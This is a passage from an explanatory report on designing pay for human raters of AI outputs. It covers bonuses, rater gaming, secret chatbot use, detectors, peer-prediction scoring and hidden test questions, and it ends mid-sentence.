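Accuracy on the math questions was about 3 percentage points higher in the pilot with the bonus, and people had slightly longer conversations with the chatbot. The comparison is weak because the researchers ran the pilots separately and did not randomly assign people between them. They worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, but found no sign of this. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, the new answer was the one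 the chatbot had given.

Better evidence is hard to find. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI help, published up to November 2023. Researchers offered bonuses in 52 of them but rarely explained how they chose the amount, and only 12 papers discussed what effect the pay might have had. The few studies that deliberately varied pay looked at different tasks and outcomes. One found that rewards changed how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that higher stakes did not affect people's trust in a model.

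### A bonus for ignoring the AI

A bonus can also change behavior in ways the employer didn't want. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) wanted people to stop accepting AI advice when they could do better themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures, each shown with an AI system's suggestion. People could accept the suggestion or classify the picture themselves, which removed the suggestion and let them pick from 16 categories.

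The researchers first showed why accepting bad advice can be rational. Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of solving a picture at 1 penny. If she would be right 70% of the time, she can expect 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 3.2 pence from solving it. Accepting an AI's suggestion instead pays more whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, so she will often accept advice from an AI that she knows is less accurate than she is.

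One group received this ordinary payment of 6 pence per correct answer. A second group had a static bonus, which paid 3 pence for any correct answer and 3 more if the person had chosen to solve the picture. The third group had a dynamic bonus, which also paid 3 pence for a correct answer but added 6 more for solving the picture only when the AI had low confidence.

The static bonus overcorrects. The person in the example still expects 3.2 pence from solving a picture, but accepting a suggestion now earns her at most 3 pence, so she can expect to earn more by rejecting suggestions even if the AI is never wrong. She can do better still by choosing "solve" and then entering the AI's answer from memory.

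| | Ordinary pay | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose "solve", then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Some people said they chose to solve pictures for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. But the second row overstates this gaming, because it also counts people who honestly worked out an answer and happened to agree. The dynamic bonus reduced the problem by paying nothing extra on pictures where the AI was probably right. It also made the work more mentally demanding, which partly explains why that group completed fewer pictures.

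The accuracy results are less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report that both bonuses changed overall accuracy with P values below 0.001, but the differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a P value of around 0.6. Even the larger gain on pictures where people usually beat the AI could be due to chance by the same calculation. The drop in accepted suggestions, however, is large enough to be convincing.

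A rating project could easily create the same problem by showing raters an AI model's draft verdict and paying them more for "independent" judgments. A rater who copied the draft and marked it as her independent judgment would earn the bonus, and the developer would record the AI's verdict as a human one. Collecting the rater's verdict before showing her the draft would prevent this, but it would take more of her time.

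### A bonus for finding something new

Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), describes a bonus that made red teamers worse at part of their job. Red teamers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model so that its developer can fix the problem. They often find the same few problems repeatedly, so Walter and his coauthors on the chapter, Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet, tried paying them for novelty.

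In two experiments, 521 and 554 online participants were asked to get a small language model to produce harassing text in three separate chats. Software scored each response from 0 to 1 for severity and for novelty, which was based on how much the response differed in meaning from earlier ones in the same group. The control group's bonus depended on severity alone, while the other group's depended on severity multiplied by novelty. Participants in the second group saw both scores as they worked.

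Suppose a response scored 0.8 for severity and 0.4 for novelty. Someone in the control group would earn 80% of the standard bonus, and someone in the novelty group only 32%. The novelty group might then do worse because the work paid less. So in the second experiment, the researchers changed the novelty scale to run from 1 to 2, and the same response would earn someone in the novelty group 112% of the standard bonus.

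The novelty group did worse both times:

| | Experiment 1: control | Experiment 1: novelty bonus | Experiment 2: control | Experiment 2: novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty (0 to 1) | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Severity × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Severity fell by 28% in the first experiment and 22% in the second, and both falls are statistically clear. Novelty hardly changed. The evidence that the combined score fell is weaker (two-sided P values of 0.050 and 0.074), but neither experiment showed the rise that the researchers had predicted.

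Walter thinks people struggled to pursue two goals at once. Lower pay can't explain the result of the second experiment, where the novelty group could earn more and sent about as many messages as the control group. The novelty group also got less severe responses when using the same approaches as the control group, which fits with divided attention. The novelty score may have been little help, because people could see from it that others had already found something similar, but not where else to look. Nobody measured mental load directly, so divided attention remains a plausible guess.

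Among responses above a minimum severity, the novelty group usually did score higher for novelty. Walter concludes that projects should set a minimum quality before rewarding novelty. The advice is sensible, but this analysis doesn't prove it would work. The bonus itself affected which responses passed the minimum, so the people left in each group may have differed in skill.

Rewarding variety doesn't always backfire. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for giving an AI agent many varied commands slightly increased the errors collected per dollar. Those workers could vary a command without making it harder to write, whereas the red teamers had to find something both new and severe. People paid to write requests meant to defeat a model are in much the same position as the red teamers. Their employer might do better to pay for any request that defeats the model and remove the duplicates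 itself.

### Does pay drive out interest in the work?

Some psychologists also object that performance pay can displace intrinsic motivation. A rater who enjoys picking arguments apart may come to see it as something she does for money, and lose interest when the bonus is too small or stops.

In a typical experiment on rewards and motivation, researchers reward some people for doing an interesting task, such as a puzzle, then leave everyone alone to see who keeps doing it for free. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Rewards for taking part, for finishing and for doing well all reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had received a reward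 would spend more time on the task than one who hadn't in about 39 to 42% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Praise and other positive feedback increased the time people chose to spend.

Robert Eisenberger, David Pierce and Judy Cameron disputed this in a reply the same year, arguing that the effect depends on what people must do to earn the reward. In their view, paying for minimal or vaguely defined work suggests that the task is trivial, while paying for a specific, high standard suggests that it matters and can increase interest. Deci and his colleagues' own results partly support this, because rewards for doing well did not significantly reduce how interesting people said the task was. But those rewards did reduce the time people chose to spend on it, and the two sides disagreed about which measure and which experiments to trust.

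The larger problem for a rating project is that these experiments mostly measure what people do after the reward ends. Feedback raters rarely work for free, and a developer mainly wants to know how well they work while they are being paid. The most relevant evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford, which combined results for more than 212,000 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better whether or not they also had an incentive, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Incentives predicted the quantity of work better than intrinsic motivation did, but intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality.

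These findings are mostly correlations, and people may enjoy a task because they are good at it. The analysis also found that interest predicted performance less well when pay depended directly on results. That weaker link may be harmless in proofreading, where the number of errors found measures most of what the employer wants. A score for judging condolence letters measures much less of what the developer wants, so the developer relies on the rater to care about the rest.

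Very small bonuses may be the worst choice. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini that Ho and colleagues describe, students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Students scored higher with a large enough bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, but lower with a very small one. They may have lost interest, or they may have taken the small payment as a sign that their effort was worth little.

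## How do raters game the scores they are judged on?

A bonus gives raters a reason to try harder at whatever it rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this causes trouble when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples was a proposal to pay schoolteachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating.

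### Speed against care

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her attention between tasks. Because people take some pleasure in working, she willingly supplies a certain amount of attention for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she splits it. She will supply more only for extra pay.

Suppose a rater willingly gives six hours a day. She spends s of them getting through comparisons and c of them checking facts, and the day's work is worth s × c to the developer. The two are multiplied because neither is any use alone. On a fixed wage, the developer can ask for three hours of each. If it then adds a bonus for the number of comparisons, every hour of checking costs her money, so she stops checking and perhaps works a seventh hour for the bonus:

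| Pay | Hours on speed | Hours on care | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Bonus for speed only | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal bonus for speed and care | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |

A bonus would help if the developer could measure both care and speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when it can't measure care, the best contract in a case like this has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

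The proof assumes that the worker has no preference about how she spends her time, but many raters have one. If a rater gets satisfaction worth $4 an hour from careful work, a speed bonus worth $3 an hour won't change how she works, but one worth $5 will. Intrinsic motivation therefore protects the part of the job that nobody measures, unless the bonus is large enough to outweigh it.

Care is especially hard to measure in AI feedback because so many judgments have no answer key. The trained model's performance depends on raters' care, but *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that it becomes known late and reflects everyone's work at once, so it is a poor measure of any one rater's care. If a developer rewarded a noisy measure of care as strongly as speed, luck would decide much of a rater's pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) argues that when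 care is this hard to measure, the employer should weaken the rewards for both speed and care.

The lecture also covers workers who can raise a score without doing any of the real work. Say a point of real quality is worth $1 to a developer, but the rater score counts real and faked points alike. Producing e points of either kind costs the rater e²/2 dollars' worth of effort, so each point is harder than the last. If the bonus is b dollars per point, she produces b points of each kind, and the two sides together gain:

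b − b²/2 − b²/2 = b − b²

Less money should depend on scores that are easier to game. A $1 bonus has no net benefit, because the effort raters spend on faking cancels the gain. The best bonus is 50 cents, but it would be $1 if faking were impossible.

Holmström's real example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily. Some of them opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

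Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also gives a reason to pay raters for performance. It predicts that people who work from home need stronger incentives, presumably because they have more distractions. Most feedback raters work from home, but the quality of their work is hard to measure, which is a reason for weaker incentives. A developer could deal with this conflict by splitting the job, as Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend. It could pay some people by the item to check whether links work, and others by the hour to judge whether an argument is sound.

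### What each measure invites

Four measures come up in accounts of rating work, and each leaves a different part of the job unrewarded:

| What pay depends on | How a rater can game it | Effect on the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing within a time limit | Skim, or judge by a shortcut cue | Slow-to-find errors pass, and shared shortcuts spread |
| Agreement with a reviewer | Guess what the reviewer will say | One person's view appears many times |
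| Hours logged | Stretch the work | Fewer ratings for the money, but little bias |
| Making the AI model fail | Write trick questions or mark right answers wrong | Unnatural prompts and false corrections |

**Time limits.** The communications specialist who told Bianet about her shrinking time allowance earned nothing for a task that ran over. Under such a rule, a contractor on $30 an hour with ten minutes per answer might notice after nine minutes that a citation looks invented. Checking it would take four more minutes. She earns $5 if she submits now, and nothing for thirteen minutes of work if she checks. The rule discourages checking most strongly on the answers that need it most, and training on the resulting ratings can teach a model that errors are not penalized if they take long enough to find.

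Holmström notes that all-or-nothing targets often invite gaming. A salesperson who has already met this month's target may hold back sales for the next one. A steady commission gives her the same reason to sell every day. Paying raters for overruns at the normal rate would remove the sudden loss at ten minutes, but it would cost more and give some raters a reason to dawdle.

Raters who skim are sometimes following instructions rather than gaming their scores. In 2023, guidelines for rating Google's chatbot Bard told workers they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One training example asked them to judge Bard's dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. A rater named Stackhouse told Fortune (2023) that an automated system flagged people for taking their time. Google disputed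 this and said its contractor Appen handled performance reviews.

Raters who are scored on agreement with a reviewer can game the score by predicting the reviewer's choice instead of judging for themselves. This is harmless if the question has a right answer and the reviewer knows it, but on matters of taste it can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer the warmer of two condolence letters, but the reviewer prefers the plainer one. If forty raters judged for themselves, the warmer letter would get about 24 votes. If 30 of them instead vote for the letter they expect the reviewer to choose, it gets about six. The developer then sees 85% of raters choosing the plainer letter, even though most careful readers prefer the warmer one.

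Workers describe the pressure to please reviewers more clearly than their responses to it. Bianet reports that contractors on the communications specialist's project worried that one poorly rated task would end their contracts, while team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing rubrics. The reviewers may have weak incentives too. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, R, who wrote math problems for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem. R's advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks involved reviewing other people's problems, which paid $25.

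**Hourly pay.** Raters paid by the hour can take longer than they need on tasks, though clear cases are hard to find in press reports and workers' accounts. Employers' monitoring has also caused disputes. In April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included invasive screen monitoring and unpaid waiting time, according to Bianet. Stretching tasks wastes the developer's money but does little harm to the ratings. However, it makes time records useless for judging care, because a rater who gets a verdict from a chatbot in ten seconds can look diligent by waiting before submitting it.

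R earned nothing for a problem if the model solved it quickly, so he could lose an hour's pay by writing a good question that turned out to be too easy. circe says he enjoyed hunting for problems the model would fail to solve. A less patient rater could instead write an ambiguous question or use a trick no real user would think of. The model would then train on puzzles that have little to do with its ordinary work.

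Paying raters only for problems the model fails also selects for the raters' own mistakes. Suppose the model solves 95% of a rater's problems, and the rater gets 3% of her own answers wrong. In 1,000 problems, the model fails about 50. On about 28 others, the model is right and the rater's answer key is wrong. More than a third of the apparent failures are false, even though the rater is honest. A dishonest rater can add as many more as the reviewers let through. Each false failure trains the model to treat a correct answer as a mistake, so it is worth paying properly for a second mathematician's approval.

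### Alleged spam on Scale AI's work for Google

The most serious public allegations concern Scale, which supplied Google until Meta bought a 49% stake. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes an investigation by Inc. magazine, which obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a program meant to use specialists to train Google's AI systems. According to the documents, for 11 months in 2023 and 2024 contributors flooded the program with spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

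Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway. After Scale caught them, some came back using software that disguised their location. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients required, and that Scale's allocation team once sent the manager's group 800 spammers. Supervisors were advised to use a detector called ZeroGPT to look for AI-written entries.

Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam "before anything goes to customers". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the documents cover what came into Scale's system, not how much of it reached Google. Landymore suggests that leftover gibberish might explain some of the poor answers in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence.

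If the allegations are accurate, Scale was paying for submissions that nobody had time to read. The multitask model is hardly needed to explain the spam, since a fixed wage would have attracted spammers too. Basic checks on who was doing the work would have helped more than a better bonus.

Scale AI's reported countermeasures also affected honest contributors. Memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that labeled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", next to their private email addresses. Other files named people the company had "mistakenly banned". Scale said it was investigating and had stopped employees from sharing such documents publicly.

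### How many raters hand the work to an AI model?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers submit AI-written text, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a detector on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed, then applied it to the 46 new ones. It classified between 33% and 46% of them as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Because the sample was so small, the true share for even the lower figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%.

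A larger study the next month gave a similar result. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and estimated that 33% to 35% had used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used it for open-ended questions. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since the first comes from a detector and the second from self-reports.

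Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The survey can't show what share of workers use AI. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

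None of these figures covers people who rate AI outputs for a living. The summary task is most like writing rubrics, ideal answers or reasons for a verdict, where a chatbot can save a lot of time. A rater who only has to click on the better of two responses may still need ten minutes to read them, so a rater paid by the item also has much to gain from pasting both into a chatbot.

### What prevention achieved

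In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues tried to stop people using AI. They randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some received an indirect request to use their own words, others a direct request not to use AI, and the rest neither. The researchers also made copying harder for some, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table shows the estimated share of AI use:

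| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by over 40%. But among the summaries that seemed human-written, those by people who had received the direct request contained fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Both obstacles have probably become less effective since 2023, because chatbots can now read images and some tools work without copying and pasting.

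Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Of the 31 workers the researchers identified from near-certain signs, such as impossibly fast work or stray text copied from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it. A small payment may make people more honest. In a later caption-writing experiment, reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) first asked 208 participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. The researchers then offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag their writing, and 29 predicted that it would.

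### Detectors and wrongful accusations

Veselovsky and colleagues' first detector was right about 97% of the time even on abstracts it hadn't seen in training, but they built it for this one task. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, caught only six of ten summaries they generated with ChatGPT. A rating project has many kinds of task, and its raters can use many different models.

An imperfect AI detector can flag many honest raters. If 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, a detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 60 AI users and 45 honest raters. A manager who dismissed everyone flagged would be wrong about more than two in five of them.

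Researchers often act on weaker evidence than that. Among the 44 respondents in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, the most common clues were a machine-like style and unusually fast work, and only five had used detection software. Seventeen rejected the submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell AI-assisted answers from human ones in this kind of work.

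Workers on commercial projects may never learn what they were accused of. Outlier closed R's account and said it could not provide "specific details regarding the nature of the violation". In *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) reports similar complaints of opaque dismissals from contractors who trained AI for Uber and Google. Raters who don't know which rule they allegedly broke can't contest the decision, so the employer loses its best chance to discover that the detector was wrong.

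When raters only choose between two responses, they produce no writing that a detector could check for AI use. Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't solve the problem either. In a study of text labeling, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less. An employer that dismissed people for low agreement would lose honest crowd workers before it caught anyone copying an AI model. Copying may be hardest to detect in matters of taste. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that AI models could stand in for people more easily when rating films than when checking facts.

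### Scoring what raters add to an AI model's answers

A developer can instead look for information in a rater's choices that an AI model's choices don't contain. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) built such a test from peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a rater against other raters when nobody knows the correct answer.

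The developer first has an AI model answer the same questions as the raters, then groups the questions by the model's answers. Where the model picked response A, honest raters choose A on 80% of the questions, and any two of them agree on 80%. Some of that agreement would happen anyway because A is popular. To measure this, the developer compares one rater's verdict on one question with the other's verdict on a different question from the group. These match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The honest rater's score is the remaining 12 percentage points, which are agreement about particular questions that the model's answer can't explain.

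A rater who copies the same model answers A every time. She agrees with an honest rater 80% of the time when they judge the same question, and also 80% of the time when their verdicts come from different questions. Because the two rates are equal, her score is zero. Two copiers also score zero, even though they agree with each other 100% of the time and a simple agreement score would rank them above the honest raters.

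Zhang and colleagues tried this on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, so the evidence comes from the kind of work that feedback raters do. They had no record of who had really cheated, so they replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Some of these copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the commonest answer. The figures show how often an honest rater outscored a cheater when the researchers drew one of each at random, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

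| Scoring method | Average | Bottom tenth of trials, at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement beyond chance, ignoring the AI model | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement beyond chance, given the AI model's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The new method is clearly better, especially in the worst mixes of cheaters, where the others often ranked cheaters above honest raters. But an average of 0.85 means a cheater outscores an honest rater about 15% of the time. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult questions or were cheating themselves. The score could help decide whose work to review, but it is too weak to justify withholding someone's pay.

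The method also depends on guessing which model the cheaters use, and it works less well when the developer guesses wrong. A rater could defeat it by forming her own opinion first and then blending it with the AI's, though that would take more effort than copying. A more basic limit is that the method rewards what people have in common beyond the model's answers, which will shrink if models get better at predicting human preferences. Before the researchers adjusted for the model's answers, GPT-4's choices were already more closely related to people's choices than two experts' choices were to each other. The models in the study are old by 2026 standards, so a developer would need to repeat the test with current ones.

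### Why another model's preferences do a different kind of harm

Raters who copy the same chatbot all repeat its mistakes, so collecting more ratings doesn't average those mistakes out, just as it doesn't when raters rely on the same shortcut cue. If the chatbot prefers long, confident answers, the reward model learns that preference as if it came from people.

Developers already use AI models as judges, and doing so openly can be sensible. They know the ratings come from AI, pay far less for them and can check them against human ratings. That check becomes unreliable when human raters secretly copy an AI model's ratings. Suppose an AI judge agrees with careful people 80% of the time, and the developer hires raters to measure this. If the raters copy 40% of their ratings from the same AI model and rate the rest carefully, the measured agreement is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88%. The judge's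 apparent error rate falls from 20% to 12% although its judgment hasn't changed.

Something similar happens when an employer shows raters the AI's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators and found that people who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Models then scored much higher when tested against those labels than against labels from people working unaided. On some labels the increase was as large as 0.56 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The annotators weren't cheating, so honest raters can also make a model's opinion look like human approval.

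Copying also reduces variety. Veselovsky and colleagues found that AI-written summaries resembled one another much more than human ones (45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity). Developers who want to know how different people react to an answer lose the unusual reactions first.

The same researchers warn against treating all AI use as cheating. By one measure the AI-written summaries were better, because they kept 40% of the essential keywords while human ones kept 31%. A chemist who asks a chatbot to tidy the wording of a rubric has probably improved it, but one who asks it which answer is better gives the developer nothing it couldn't have got itself. A project could let raters mark where they had used AI, without losing pay for admitting it, and keep those ratings separate. Twelve of the researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey did something similar, keeping suspected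 AI responses in the data with a label.

### Do people work differently when an AI grades them?

AI models can increasingly check raters' written work in place of a paid human reader. In Almog and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT graded every caption for a total of $11.67. Three graduate students needed an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

The 208 participants, whom the researchers recruited on Prolific in November 2024, wrote captions for 20 photographs and earned $1 for each one that ranked in the top 30%. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade them, and the other half knew that a person would. Both kinds of grader later scored all the captions:

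| | Expected a human grader | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Almog and colleagues conclude that people who expected an AI grader wrote more but did worse work. The finding of worse work depends on comparing captions of the same length, where both the human and AI graders preferred captions by people who had expected a human. Without that adjustment, the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, partly because they were longer. Adjusting for length is useful, but it leaves out the extra detail people added because they expected an AI grader.

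The doubling of pasted text is the more worrying result for a rating project, though it depends on a small number of people. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and produced about three quarters of all the pasted captions. If a handful of them had by chance been in the other group, the gap would have been much smaller. Pasted text is also only a proxy for AI use, since people can paste their own writing.

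The researchers suspect that people who expected a human grader kept their captions short because they thought a person would prefer that. But the human graders, who were graduate students, rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. An extra 100 characters raised the students' grade by about one point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. Raters who try to guess a reviewer's taste can therefore make their work worse without improving their score.

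Participants who expected a human grader also said that a high grade would please them more, regardless of the money (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). If that feeling makes people more careful, replacing human reviewers with AI could remove a source of motivation that doesn't depend on bonuses. In the experiment, which lasted about 75 minutes, participants wrote captions, so the results are more relevant to rubrics and written reasons than to simple comparisons. A developer could test a cheaper compromise on its own raters by having AI do most of the grading, having people read a random share, and telling raters about this arrangement.

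## Can hidden test questions make careful rating pay?

Reading even a random share of a rater's work takes a reviewer's time. Hidden test questions take less time to mark because the developer already knows the answers and software can check them. If pay depends on the tests and a rater can't tell which items are tests, she has to treat every item as a possible test. Economists study such arrangements with the principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the developer) pays an agent (here the rater) for effort the principal can't see.

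### How large the bonus has to be

A developer hides n tests in a batch of work and pays a bonus, b, to any rater who gets at least k of them right. It also pays a base amount, w, whatever happens. Careful work costs the rater c dollars' worth of effort and gives her a chance q of getting each test right. Careless work costs her nothing and gives her a lower chance, r. If her errors are independent, a careful rater passes with probability

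P(q) = Σ [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

A careless rater passes with probability P(r), which is the same formula with r in place of q. Careful work is the rater's best choice if it leaves her at least as well off:

w + b × P(q) − c ≥ w + b × P(r), which means b ≥ c / [P(q) − P(r)]

Base pay doesn't affect the rater's choice because she gets it either way. With ten test questions and a pass mark of eight, a careful rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.93, and a careless one who is right 60% of the time passes with probability 0.17. Care therefore raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.76. If care costs $4 for the batch, the bonus must exceed $4 / 0.76, or about $5.25. A pass mark of eight requires the smallest bonus here. The minimum rises to $5.80 with a pass mark of nine, $6.61 with seven and $11.67 with ten, which even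 careful raters usually miss.

The rater must also want the job, so w + b × P(q) − c must be at least what she could get by doing something else. Raters who expect to fail may leave, as many of Hata and colleagues' crowd workers did when they fell below a strict accuracy bar. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), a paper on automatic control, sets out the same two conditions and the usual way to apply them. The principal, here the developer, first finds the cheapest contract that produces high effort, then checks whether the effort is worth the price, which it isn't if the developer would pay $4 for better ratings and gain only $3 from them.

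With a $5.25 bonus, a careful rater receives $4.88 on average, which leaves her 88 cents better off after accounting for her effort. If she doesn't mind risk, the developer can cut her base pay by 88 cents, so careful work costs it only $4 more than careless work. But she loses the bonus through bad luck 7% of the time, and most people want extra pay for that risk.

### Raters who recognize the tests

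Research on payment rules for crowd work usually assumes, as *Millionaire* (2018) does, that tests appear at random positions among the other items, but random positions won't hide tests that look different from those items.

If the batch has 200 items, careful work costs 2 cents an item. A rater who can spot the ten tests can do them carefully for 20 cents and click through the other 190. She passes 93% of the time, as often as if she had been careful throughout. Being careful on the rest would cost her $3.80 and earn her nothing, so no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile. The developer sees her get 90% of the tests right and doesn't see that 40% of her other ratings are wrong.

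The incentive also weakens if the rater can recognize some of the tests. If she can spot five of the ten and is careful only on those, she passes 52% of the time, and the bonus needed to make being careful throughout worthwhile rises from $5.25 to about $9.50.

Workers have several ways to find hidden tests. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few tests, workers can work together to identify them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a similar problem, in which an employer reuses a small pool of questions and workers flag the ones they have seen before. Telling raters which tests they got wrong would help them learn, but it would also show them what a test looks like.

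*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) suggests how much damage recognizable tests can do. Raters compared compressed video with the original on a scale where 0 means no difference. After trying a diagnostic set on 26 workers with a record of suspicious behavior, the researchers recommended that a test file's metadata should not match the expected answer, then redesigned the tests. At a level of compression that viewers shouldn't notice, the average rating was −1.60 without tests, −1.92 with the original tests and −0.09 with the new ones. The original tests had apparently let bad data through. The new ones rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the remaining participants passed a second set of hidden tests in 97.5% of cases.

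People who rate video quality do work similar to that of feedback raters, but hidden test questions are easier to build for video. In AI feedback, raters might recognize a test because its responses come from an older model with a different style.

### Checking finished work at random

Instead of planting tests, a developer can have an expert re-rate a random sample of finished work. Raters can't spot these items because the sample is chosen only after they finish. But when raters correct an AI model's drafts, random checks become less useful as the model improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon that, under some payment rules, the cost of keeping people careful can grow rapidly as the AI gets more accurate.

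A simple example has the same pattern. A rater earns a bonus if an expert finds no errors in ten of her corrected drafts. Careful work costs her $4 and catches 80% of the AI's errors, while a careless rater approves everything:

| Drafts with an error | Careful rater passes | Careless rater passes | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 11% | $7.18 |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | $13.09 |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | $52.77 |

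Planting drafts with known errors avoids this problem, provided the errors are hard enough to find that a rater can't spot the tests without doing the work.

For comparisons, the main difficulty is that the expert's answer may be no more correct than the rater's. How much experts agree depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people judged AI responses and agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97. In *EMPATH* (2026), two licensed psychologists compared transcripts from emotional-support chatbots and preferred the same one in 47% of 17 cases, about what chance would produce. The sample is tiny, but docking a rater's pay for disagreeing with either psychologist would be hard to justify.

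*How Humans Help LLMs*, the earlier of two 2025 papers by Shang Liu and overlapping groups of coauthors, works out how many expert checks a developer would need. In its model, a rater judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Even careful people disagree, so let a be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first of two responses, and e the chance that the expert does. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

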